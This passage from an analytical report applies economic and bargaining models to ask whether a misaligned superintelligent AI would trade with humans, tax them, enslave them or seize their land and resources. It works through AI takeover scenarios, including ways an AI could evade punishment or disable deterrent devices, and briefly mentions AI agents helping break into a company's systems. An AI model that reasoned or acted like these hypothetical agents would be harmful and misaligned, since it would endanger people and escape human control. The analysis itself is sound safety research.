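Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts can enforce ordinary small bargains. For example, humans might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. After many exchanges, the prospect of further trade is worth more to each side than what it could gain by attacking.

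The prospect of continued trade can give an AI a reason not to attack humans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that victory over humans is worth 5 to an AI in total, and a year of trade with them is worth 1. If the relationship will last only a year, the AI attacks. If trade can continue indefinitely and the AI's yearly discount factor is 0.9, all that trade is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, which is more than victory, so the AI keeps the peace.

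Patience makes peace more likely here, whereas in Saklakov's model it makes confrontation more likely. The AI in his model risks being shut down for as long as it cooperates, and it would lose no trade by winning a conflict. Both effects would be present in practice, so giving an AI the right to trade would do little to prevent conflict if developers could still delete it whenever they liked.

In the same example, the proposal fails if the AI learns to do nearly everything for itself. If the value of a year of trade falls to 0.1, the whole future of trade is worth only 1, and the AI attacks. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to have something worth selling for longer than many people think. But they set aside the most capable AIs, conceding that these "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk from trying to destroy them.

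Trade could bring that point closer. An AI that takes payment in computing power may use it to become stronger, and Goldstein's own paper on war explains why bargains that shift power are hard to sustain. The AI could also keep every contract until it no longer needed the other party. Salib and Goldstein see these rights as a foundation for further laws that would impose duties on AIs directly, and don't claim that the rights would remove the danger of conflict.

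### Living under the AIs' laws

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that humans could be safe even if they had no useful skills. In a 2009 blog post, which Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes, he compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees mainly need the residents to respect their property, even if the residents don't share their values. If the robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, people could live comfortably on what they owned, because even a small share of such a rich economy would buy a great deal.

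In Hanson's proposal, AIs protect human property because they need the same rules to protect their own. Theft from humans would set a precedent that worried every AI that might someday be weak. This could work if AIs couldn't easily separate human property from the rest. However, European settlers in North America took land from its inhabitants while keeping strict property law among themselves. AIs could similarly exclude humans from their property rules, and they could easily tell who was excluded. Other AIs might or might not trust them less afterwards.

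Mohseni objects that someone still has to enforce the law once humans can't. If the enforcer is another AI, human safety depends on whether that AI cares about humans. If something inside each AI makes it obey the law, that is a form of alignment. Hanson can answer that AIs might enforce the rules for their own benefit, but this holds only as long as leaving humans out of the rules would hurt the AIs more than it helped them.

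Even perfect enforcement would protect only what people own. Many people live on their wages and have few assets, so they would need a transfer of income or property before their labour lost its value.

### Barnett's case for a settlement

Goldstein has said that an online exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, is much more optimistic about bargaining than Goldstein. He thinks a misaligned AI would usually lose less by compromising with humans than by fighting them, unless it were vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, including other AIs. He argues that AIs could become far richer than humans by selling their work legally, and would then have no more reason to overthrow the system than a billionaire has to rob a minimum-wage worker.

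He also denies that the usual causes of war apply well to humans and AIs. A superhuman AI could demonstrate what it can do, which would remove uncertainty about who would win. He doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since they would have different goals and need protection from one another.

In his argument, human weakness means both that people could not win a war and that an AI would gain little safety by killing them. Shulman makes the same point about guards, and it is persuasive when the AI is already secure but less so when it could still lose.

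Barnett's settlement also has to leave people enough to live on, and under the bargaining formula they can demand no more than the AI would lose by fighting. He has suggested that everyone could be far richer than today even if humans owned only 0.01 per cent of the universe. But people would first have to survive the years when nearly all the resources in use were still on Earth. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would occupy about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now takes up about a third. An AI that valued distant galaxies could let humans keep that land until its industry had moved into space, but one that needed the land to defeat a rival would have a strong reason to refuse.

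Humans could ask for more in an agreement if they could make war more damaging to the AI, perhaps by preparing to destroy its data centres and chip factories. This threat becomes weaker as the AI spreads its equipment more widely. An automatic device that would punish the AI for breaking an agreement would also deter it less over time, because the AI may find a way to disable the device. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt AI development, since the AI would have more bargaining power over the terms of any device built later.

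## Whether trade with humans pays better than taking what they have

An AI that humans can't hurt has no reason to bargain out of fear, but it might still keep them alive because their work is useful. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a partner who is worse at everything is worth trading with, and some writers apply this to humans and AI. The principle is sound, but textbook examples assume that the partner will stay alive without using anything the other side wants.

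### Comparative advantage and upkeep

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, and a human can make one unit of either. The AI is far better at making both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the human gives up only one. The human therefore has a lower opportunity cost of making B. This is called a comparative advantage in B.

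If the human spends the hour on B and sells it to the AI for 5 A, the human ends up with 5 A instead of 1. The AI also gains 5 A, because it would have given up 10 A to make that unit of B itself. Any price between 1 and 10 A leaves both better off. The AI does best at a price just above 1 A, where it gains almost 9 A from an hour of human work.

Now suppose the AI could use the human's land and energy to make another 20 A every hour. By removing the human, the AI gains 20 A and loses at most 9 A in trade. Enslaving the human is also worse for the AI than removing them, because a unit of B is worth only 10 A to the AI even if it gets that unit for free.

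Even a perfectly fair market wouldn't save a human who had to rent that land and energy, because the AI would pay up to 20 A an hour for them and the human can't earn more than 10 A. A human who owned them would be much better off, but only if someone enforced the ownership.

Progress in AI makes the problem worse. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both goods, it still gives up 10 A to make a unit of B, so it gains no more from an hour of human work. But it could now use the human's land and energy to make another 200 A. An AI a tenth as productive as the original would get only 2 A from the same land and energy, and would do better to trade. An AI could therefore gain more from trading with a person this decade but more from removing them in the next, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

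### Smith's argument and its exception

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. His argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to humans, and he thinks computing power is the most likely one. Suppose a given amount of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour, producing $1,000 of value, or an AI electrical engineer, producing $2,000, while a human doctor produces only $200 an hour. It still makes sense to use the AI as the engineer and hire the human as the doctor, since together they produce $2,200.

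Many readers replied that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society also wants more of whatever AI does best, so using AI for a less valuable task would still mean giving up a more valuable one.

But humans and computers both need energy and land. Smith included this exception in the original essay and stressed it when he reposted the essay two years later. If the owners of AI could turn energy into computing power easily enough, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. He thinks the difficulty of building chip factories may prevent this, and he expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict data centres if it doesn't.

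Smith also assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits. After a takeover, neither owners nor governments would be in charge, and the AI wouldn't need to outbid anyone for energy. Only the shortage of chips would still favour humans, because human brains would be a useful extra supply of thinking for as long as chip factories limited how much the AI could do. The shortage could last for years, but an AI that wanted more computing power would be working to end it.

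Smith cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages suddenly collapse when machines take over the last task that only humans could do. He emphasises that wages don't fall to zero, but people still starve if their wages are too low to buy enough food.

Yudkowsky makes a general version of this objection. He accepts comparative advantage and works through an example in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns, but he points out that the arithmetic assumes each side's labour will go on existing. You could sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for 77 dollars only if he valued it that much and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, humans could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make things that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

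A rough calculation supports him. Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity now uses. Even if the AI could turn only a fifth of that light into usable power, people would have to get about 1,800 times as much value from each watt as the AI did.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that trade is sure to benefit both sides only if each can refuse it. In David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. Either country could live on its own products, so it would agree only to terms that left it better off. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still divide the work between them efficiently, but might give the Portuguese nothing in return. On this view, comparative advantage can help predict what work an AI would give to humans it had kept alive, but it can't show that the AI would pay them or keep them alive.

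### Horses, ants and bees

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 per cent, from about 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). For most of the previous century, new machines had created more work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the Liverpool to Manchester railway cut the number of daily coaches between the two cities from 29 to one within about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Unlike earlier machines, the petrol engine could eventually replace horses at nearly everything.

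The same essay explains why comparative advantage didn't save horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. When the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer does better without the horse.

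Cheaper hay didn't save the horses either. Its price halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it, but a horse also needed a stable, a vet and a good deal of the farmer's time, whether or not there was work to do. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about two-thirds of the farms still using these animals in 1956 worked them for fewer than ten days that year. A 1943 study in the American South found that replacing mules with a tractor cut operating expenses by up to half for some jobs.

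The decline didn't involve much killing at first. By Csorba's figures, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food equalled 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms in 1940, and about 49 per cent in 1956. Many farmers kept old animals they were fond of and didn't replace them when they died. An AI with no such fondness for humans would have no reason to wait for them to die, especially if it needed the land soon.

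By 2003 the number of horses had recovered to about 9 million, according to an industry survey that Kilby cites, and most were kept for recreation. The number recovered because people enjoy horses, which in this report's terms is care rather than trade.

Humans have an advantage over horses because they can own things and negotiate. A horse that owned its stable in Manhattan could have sold it and lived on the money. But ownership would help humans only if an AI respected it. Legal rights for AIs might give an AI a reason to do so, but only while it still needed what humans sell.

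Humans don't trade with ants mainly because we can't explain to them what we want done, but an AI could explain to us what it wants. This weakens the common argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. Ants could do things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or leaving the kitchen. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so a few dollars' worth of sugar would be enough to pay them.

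But ants would be worth hiring because they can do some things better than our machines can. A superintelligence with good robots might have no tasks that humans could do better. People could still offer to keep out of its way, but this would be worth at most the resources the AI would otherwise use to remove them by force, and it would need fewer as it grew stronger.

European beekeepers who used straw hives often killed a colony with sulphur fumes to get its honey. Hives with removable frames, which spread in the nineteenth century, let them take honey year after year without destroying the colony. This gave beekeepers a reason to keep the bees alive, and they still have that reason because nobody has a cheaper way to make honey. Beekeepers also breed bees for docility and replace queens that don't suit them, so the colony has very little control over how it lives.

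### Punishment and escape

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, models the choice between trading and taking in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, which he revised in June 2026. In his model, humans own zinc that an AI wants for making paperclips, and the AI gives no weight to human welfare. He first assumes that humans can punish theft, then removes their advantages one at a time.

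If a government is strong enough to punish the AI, the AI does best by stealing the zinc without any response, less well by buying it, and worst if the government takes the zinc back and then fines the AI or limits its electricity. The AI therefore has to judge whether humans would punish it. If a theft does humans 10 units of harm and punishing it would lose them 4 units, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would lose them 20 units, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson notes that societies already tolerate some crime because punishing it would do them more harm than the crime does. An AI could exploit this by stealing often, in amounts too small to be worth punishing.

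Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, each controlling its own area. People can move part of their production to a rival, so if the AI takes everything this year, they will leave and it will get less in every later year. It may do better by taking only as much as people will put up with. It never pays for the zinc, because buying is now its least profitable option.

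Threatening to leave for a rival AI works only if the rival would take less from people than the AI they are fleeing. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or steals more efficiently. The rival would also have to find room for the refugees. They would bring their skills but leave their land and mines behind, so their departure would suit an AI that wanted the land.

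### Taxing people instead of robbing them

If there is only one AI, or the AIs collude, people have nowhere to flee. For this case, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with secure control of a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what its people produce. Such a ruler gains more by taxing them every year than by taking everything once, because people with nothing left have no reason to produce more than they must.

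Let $S$ be what the AI gets in the period when it steals everything, and $s$ what it gets in each period after that, when discouraged humans produce less. Let $T$ be what it gets in each period by taxing them, and $\delta$ its discount factor per period. Thompson assumes that $S > T > s$. Taxing for ever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$ to the AI, and stealing is worth $S + \delta s/(1-\delta)$. Taxing is at least as good if

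$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T.$$

The left-hand side is the income the AI would lose next period after a theft, discounted by one period. The right-hand side is what it gives up now by taxing instead of stealing. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals takes less to stop people leaving.

With $S = 10$, $T = 6$ and $s = 2$, the condition becomes $8\delta \geq 4$, so the AI taxes people if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. At $\delta = 0.9$, taxing is worth 60 to the AI and stealing is worth 28. At $\delta = 0.3$, stealing is worth about 10.9 and taxing about 8.6, so the AI steals.

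Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Several researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, so that they will have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that such proposals could backfire, because in his model an impatient AI would be more likely to steal everything. In Saklakov's model of confrontation, however, an impatient AI gains less by escaping human control. Both models could be right, in which case a short-sighted AI would be less likely to take over but more dangerous if it did.

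A patient AI might even limit its own power to tax. If people could be sure it would never take more than a fixed share, they would invest more, and the AI's share would be worth more. But it isn't clear how they could be sure, since nobody could hold the AI to the limit.

Life under this arrangement could be very bad. The AI gives people nothing in return for the tax and leaves them only enough to keep them producing. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them, and expects it to provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raise output. It would have no such reason to support people who could never work again, so an AI acting only on these incentives might keep humanity going but let most of the old and seriously disabled die.

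### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people and none expects to keep them. With no future tax income to protect, the AI will take all of any large zinc surplus that people produce. People can respond by making only enough for their own use, which leaves little worth stealing.

The AI can then ignore them and get $I$ by putting its effort into something else. Or it can pay in advance for zinc that people will produce later. A completed trade is worth $E$, but the AI has to wait for it, and its discount factor over the wait is $\beta$. It pays in advance if $\beta E \geq I$, or equivalently

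$$\beta \geq \frac{I}{E}.$$

With $E = 5$ and $I = 3$, the AI pays if $\beta$ is at least 0.6. People keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI will take what little they have.

Thompson adapted this argument from work by the economist Peter Leeson on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Travelling bandits could seize goods that already existed, but they couldn't stay and make people produce more. A superintelligence probably could, for instance by stationing machines in every mine and forcing people to work there. Those people could then no longer withhold their output.

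The case also assumes that the AI would leave people who own very little alone because stealing from them isn't worth the effort. This is plausible if they have only a small stock of zinc to steal. But people living at subsistence level still occupy land, and an AI that wanted the land could take it however little they produced.

### When an AI can replace human output

Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if it is impatient and humans have no way to punish it and nowhere to flee. His inequality also requires the AI to earn less in later periods after stealing than it would have earned from taxes, a condition he builds into the ranking of payoffs.

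This is reasonable if $s$ covers only what discouraged humans still produce. But an AI that seized a mine could put its own machines in it, so $s$ should include what those machines produce. With $S = 10$ and $T = 6$ as before, the table shows how patient the AI must be as $s$ rises.

| Income per period after stealing ($s$) | Lowest $\delta$ at which the AI prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
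| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | None below 1 |

Once $s$ is at least as large as $T$, $S - s$ is no larger than $S - T$, the AI's immediate gain from stealing. Discounting makes $S - s$ count for even less, so no $\delta$ below 1 can satisfy the condition. If $s$ is greater than $T$, a more patient AI gains more by stealing, which is worse for humans. At $s = 8$, an AI with $\delta = 0.5$ gains 6 more by stealing than by taxing, and one with $\delta = 0.9$ gains 22 more.

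The worked example of goods A and B falls in this range. An hour of human work was worth 10 A to the AI, so it had to collect less than 10 A in tax to leave the human anything. It could make 20 A by using the human's land and energy itself.

So Thompson's result depends on human output being hard to replace. He defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at making zinc, he argues, its processing power may be more useful for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines, in which case it would gain more by leaving the zinc to humans.

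Like Smith's argument, this works if the AI is short of processing power and has plenty of land and energy. But a superintelligence could keep its most advanced processing for other work and build simple controllers to run a mine, as mining companies already do for driverless trucks. It would give up only the materials and energy that went into them. A human miner also needs food, housing and years of upbringing. The footnote gives a reason to use human labour that is already available, but it doesn't show that the labour is worth more than everything needed to sustain it.

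The assumption is most plausible just after a takeover, when the AI may still rely on human workers to run power stations and factories. $s$ is low then, because the AI would get little from seized property it couldn't operate. As it builds robots, $s$ rises. If $s$ starts at 2 and grows by half a unit a year, while $S$ and $T$ stay at 10 and 6, an AI with $\delta = 0.9$ would tax humans for seven years and then take everything. Humans who know this would want to bargain for their later safety before their work loses its value.

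Some human products might stay irreplaceable because the AI wants them to come from humans. People still use horses for racing and pony rides because they want a horse, not a machine. An AI might similarly want human art or want to study human behaviour. But it might need only a few people for this, and only until it had learned enough to simulate the rest.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI with no use for human inputs. He expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might still harm people through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that humans could then pay it to stop, and that they would offer more if the harm were greater. But what the AI would accept depends on what it wants, and by assumption it needs nothing from humans. A self-sufficient AI could also have a use for more land and energy, so it doesn't follow that it would have little reason to steal.

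Trade can still help if the AI cares about humans slightly. In the example with goods A and B, an indifferent AI would remove the human to gain 20 A an hour. One that cared slightly would give up only about 11 A an hour to keep the human alive, because it would recover nearly 9 through trade. It could reduce this loss by moving people into smaller homes that used less energy. If their land and energy were worth only 5 A an hour, the AI would gain by keeping them even if it didn't care about them, unless it had a machine that could do the same work for less.

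## How much alignment coexistence still requires

Threats and trade both protect humans less as AI improves, so their survival comes to depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni combines threats, trade and care in one bargaining model and works out how much alignment humans need once they can no longer trade with the AI or threaten it. He concludes that for an AI with insatiable goals, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. Christiano expects a very small amount of care to be enough. Mohseni's formula can give either answer, depending on how the AI's use for resources grows and how little humans need.

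### The bargain

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share $x$, their payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ measures how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Before AI, humans have everything and $s = 1$, so their payoff is $b = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI raises $s$, so people can then reach the same payoff with a smaller share, $x_h = 1/s$. If resources become ten times as productive in human hands, a tenth of them is enough.

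The AI's output towards its own goal is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x} \\ \theta\kappa(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x}. \end{cases}$$

Capability, $\kappa$, is how much the AI achieves with a unit of resources. The threshold $\bar{x}$ is the smallest share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Independence, $\theta$, is the fraction of its output the AI keeps if the share falls below that threshold. Alignment, $\alpha$, is the weight the AI's payoff gives to the human payoff, and the AI's own output gets the remaining weight, $1-\alpha$.

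Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni applies the word to humans and AI only if each does better than it would without the other, which for humans means a payoff above $b = 0.632$. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, the payoff it gets if talks fail. For humans this is $(1-\delta)b$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they would lose, either by fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. At $\delta = 0.8$ they would have 0.126 without a deal and would accept anything better. A peaceful deal could therefore leave people with little more than a fifth of what they had before AI.

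### What humans can get from an AI that doesn't care

Suppose $\alpha = 0$. An AI that takes everything and works alone produces $\kappa\theta$. If it leaves humans enough to keep them cooperating, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$. It gains from the deal only if

$$\kappa(1-x) > \kappa\theta, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 1-\theta.$$

Capability cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from human help but also produces more without it, in the same proportion. Since people need at least $x_h$, they can stay above their baseline only while $\theta < 1 - x_h$ (or $1-\bar{x}$, if the threshold is the larger share). With $s = 10$, a deal remains possible until the AI can produce 90 per cent of its output alone. Comparative advantage isn't enough, because humans' contribution must be worth more than the share they need.

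Even when a good deal is possible, the AI may be able to insist on a worse one. Mohseni uses a standard bargaining solution in which the agreement maximises

$$(u_H - d_H)^{1-p}\,(u_A - d_A)^{p},$$

where $d_H$ and $d_A$ are the two disagreement points and $p$ is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. As $p$ approaches 1, humans get only what they would have had without a deal or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more. With $s = 10$, $\bar{x} = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.5$, those payoffs are 0.316 and 0.393. Humans end up with 0.393, far below their baseline, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

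An AI's bargaining power can leave humans with a bad deal well before its independence rules out a good one. Mohseni traces one possible transition in which humans need a third of the resources and the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow. A deal that leaves humans better off than before AI is possible until independence reaches about 0.67, but the AI's terms fall below that standard when independence reaches about 0.34.

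Humans could demand a larger share if they were able to destroy some of the AI's output. If they could destroy a fraction $\gamma$ of its potential output, an indifferent AI would accept a human share of up to $1-\theta+\gamma$. Suppose they could destroy 5 units of output from a fully independent AI. That is half of what the AI can produce at $\kappa = 10$, but 0.5 per cent at $\kappa = 1,000$. If people need a tenth of the resources, the threat no longer secures that share once $\kappa$ passes 50. Mohseni doesn't count peace that rests only on threats as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans weren't there.

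Mohseni argues that partnerships between very unequal organisms, which critics might cite as counterexamples, last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Cells generally need the mitochondria inside them, for example, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the job it had needed them for.

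### Halting AI when it can't make a binding promise

In Mohseni's model, humans can halt AI development after a first period and keep their existing terms, or continue towards a more capable, independent AI and accept whatever bargain follows. Because of the commitment problem, they may halt even when continuing could have benefited both sides.

In his worked example, capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and $s$ rises from 3 to 10. An AI with $\alpha = 0.8$ agrees in the first period to leave humans all the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.950. After the transition, humans could get the same payoff from 30 per cent of the resources, and the AI's payoff would rise from 0.76 to about 14.8. Both sides would gain if humans got slightly more than 30 per cent. But if the AI became fully independent and had all the bargaining power, humans would get a payoff of only 0.126,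 so they halt.

Mohseni repeats the calculation for many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI has no alignment, then in 65 per cent of the combinations humans halt even though some later division would have suited both sides better. The figure is 86 per cent at $\alpha = 0.8$, 43 per cent at 0.99 and zero from 0.998 upwards. Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it improves the present terms, which gives humans more to lose.

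The result assumes that humans act as one party and can halt. Competing companies and governments might fail to agree to halt, and people would then face the later bargain without having chosen it.

### How much care makes up for lost leverage

Now suppose the AI is fully independent and humans can't harm it. To return them to their baseline, it must give up the share $x_h$, which would have added $\kappa x_h$ to its own output. In return, the human payoff rises by $b$. The AI prefers to do this only if

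$$\alpha b \ge (1-\alpha)\,\kappa x_h, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b}.$$

Mohseni proves that this minimum holds under any bargaining rule, as long as extra resources bring people diminishing benefits. If the AI has all the bargaining power, coexistence requires more alignment than the minimum, because the AI stops giving once it values the next bit of resources more than the benefit to people. The threshold is then $\kappa/(\kappa + s/e)$.

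The figures below come from putting numbers into these two formulas and aren't in Mohseni's paper.

| Human productivity ($s$) | Share humans need ($x_h$) | Capability ($\kappa$) | Minimum $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1 billion | 1 billionth | 1,000 | about 2 in a million | about 3 in a million |

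Mohseni warns that the value of $\alpha$ depends on the units used for the two payoffs. Measuring an AI's output in grams instead of kilograms raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 1,000 and the minimum $\alpha$ from 0.14 to 0.994, although the AI behaves as before. So 0.994 doesn't mean that an AI must share 99.4 per cent of human values. He relies only on the direction of change, which is the same in any fixed units.

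Rearranging the condition removes the problem with units:

$$\frac{\alpha b}{(1-\alpha)\kappa} \ge x_h.$$

The left-hand side is the largest share of the resources that the AI would give up so that humans have their baseline instead of nothing. The AI must be willing to give up a tenth of all resources in the first three rows of the table, and a billionth in the last row. A billionth is the top of Christiano's range for the share the AI would lose by sparing humans.

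An AI may also care about something that only partly reflects human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If only a tenth of that measure responds to their actual welfare, an AI with $\alpha = 0.9$ bargains like one with $\alpha = 0.47$.

### Does the AI's use for resources outgrow human needs?

The minimum $\alpha$ depends only on $\kappa x_h$, which is how much of its own goal the AI loses by leaving humans what they need. Since $x_h = 1/s$, this loss equals $\kappa/s$, the ratio of capability to human productivity. If both rise a thousandfold, the AI needs no more alignment than before.

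The required alignment approaches 1 only if the AI's use for resources outgrows the fall in what humans need, without limit. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what humans at their baseline would gain from the same unit. He says the premise could be false.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a weaker kind of insatiability in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They argue, as Yudkowsky does in his essay on sunlight, that an AI will want more resources if it has even one goal that more resources could always serve.

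This is a good reason to expect that an AI would always have some use for Earth, but it doesn't show that the use would be large. In their own example, an AI wants only to keep one car red. Suppose its chance of failure is one in a million and would halve if its resources doubled. Giving up a billionth of its resources would raise that chance by about one in a thousand trillion. The AI would always benefit from more resources, but almost any care for humans would outweigh this loss.

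Mohseni tests the premise by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. About 42 per cent of the combinations require an $\alpha$ of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grows with capability, and none do when it doesn't. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't probabilities. He also sets $s$ no higher than 100, so humans always need at least 1 per cent of the resources, which is ten million times the largest share in Christiano's range. The tests therefore don't cover the case Christiano has in mind.

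One objection to Mohseni is that growth will shrink the share of resources needed to support humans. He agrees that this lowers the degree of alignment required, but points out that an indifferent AI would still lose something by leaving people even a small share. He adds that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

That limit applies to the amount people need, but the share of the AI's resources this represents can keep shrinking as the AI expands into space. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so for an AI that collected the rest, leaving Earth its sunlight corresponds to an $s$ of about 2 billion. With $\kappa = 1,000$, the formula then suggests that a trace of care would be enough.

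But capturing the Sun's output also lets the AI achieve far more. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, and each watt makes the same number, then $\kappa$ grows by the same factor of 2 billion. Earth's sunlight would make as many paperclips as before, so the AI would need as much alignment to give it up as it did when it had only Earth. An AI that cares about what fraction of the possible paperclips it makes would need much less alignment, because losing Earth's sunlight would barely change that fraction.

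The disagreement between Christiano and the pessimists therefore depends partly on whether an AI's concern for humans grows with its ambitions. Christiano's argument works best for an AI that would set aside a fixed share of its resources for humans. Mohseni's result describes an AI whose concern for humans stays the same while it finds ever larger uses for what they have. We can't tell which kind of AI people will build from how little an AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight.

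In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls a similar assumption "rapid swamping". The assumption is that an AI could achieve enough of some goal to outweigh, by its own values, the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks the usual arguments don't establish this. He says that more money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare.

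He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model understood the objection, but it is little evidence of how a far more powerful AI would weigh its goals. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 test in which about 700 OpenAI agents helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, even though they could presumably have explained why this was wrong.

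### Survival, welfare and control

In Mohseni's formula, an AI needs almost as much alignment to keep people alive as to keep them at their pre-AI baseline. With $s = 10$ and $\kappa = 1,000$, reducing humans' share of resources from a tenth to a thousandth lowers the minimum $\alpha$ only from 0.994 to 0.990. The AI gives up only a hundredth as much, but the human payoff also falls, from 0.632 to 0.01.

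This happens because the human payoff in the model rises smoothly from zero, with no separate value for being alive, which an AI might care about. If half of the baseline payoff came from people being alive, and a hundred-thousandth of the resources could keep them alive, the minimum $\alpha$ would be only about 0.03. Bare survival therefore requires much less alignment than welfare if the AI values people's lives themselves, but not if it only adds up how well off they are.

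The model also does not predict whether an AI with no care for people would kill anyone. It takes as given $\delta$, the share of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails. At $\delta = 0.95$ they keep 5 per cent, which could mean that everyone is poor or that most people have died.

In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed AI activity makes it shrink. Both effects get stronger as the number of AIs per person rises. They find that AIs could keep doing some useful work for humans but too little to stop the population from dying out.

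In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs' dependence on humans protects people even without a bargain. If AIs need humans to restore them after failures that hit many AIs at once, they become more vulnerable as the human population shrinks. The number of AIs then falls, which reduces the harm to humans, so under the model's assumptions AIs can't drive humanity to extinction. This limit may no longer apply to AIs that can restore themselves.

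Some people also want to be able to correct an AI, however comfortable it makes them. Mohseni gives control a weight $c$ in the human payoff and lets $\rho$ be the probability that humans with full control would correct the AI. He also assumes that no gain in comfort could make up for losing all control. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans can stay above their baseline only if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\rho\bar{g}}{\rho\bar{g} + c},$$

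where $\bar{g}$, at most 1, is how much the AI values what it achieves of its own goal. With $c = 0.3$ and $\bar{g} = 1$, the AI needs an $\alpha$ of 0.25 if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 0.75 if $\rho$ is 0.9. Better oversight requires more care because the AI gives up more by accepting it. This requirement doesn't rise with capability, but it applies even to an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy.

Mohseni uses this result to answer Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He takes Barnett to argue that satisfying people takes few resources, so an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but only about people who care about nothing except what they can consume.

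### Would a satisfied AI leave people alone?

Another objection is that an AI might get all it wants without taking anything from humans. Mohseni accepts that $\delta$ would then be zero, so people would keep their baseline even if the AI didn't care about them, though they would have no mutualism with it. He answers that an AI with insatiable goals would want what humans have. This answer depends on the same premise as his claim about near-perfect alignment.

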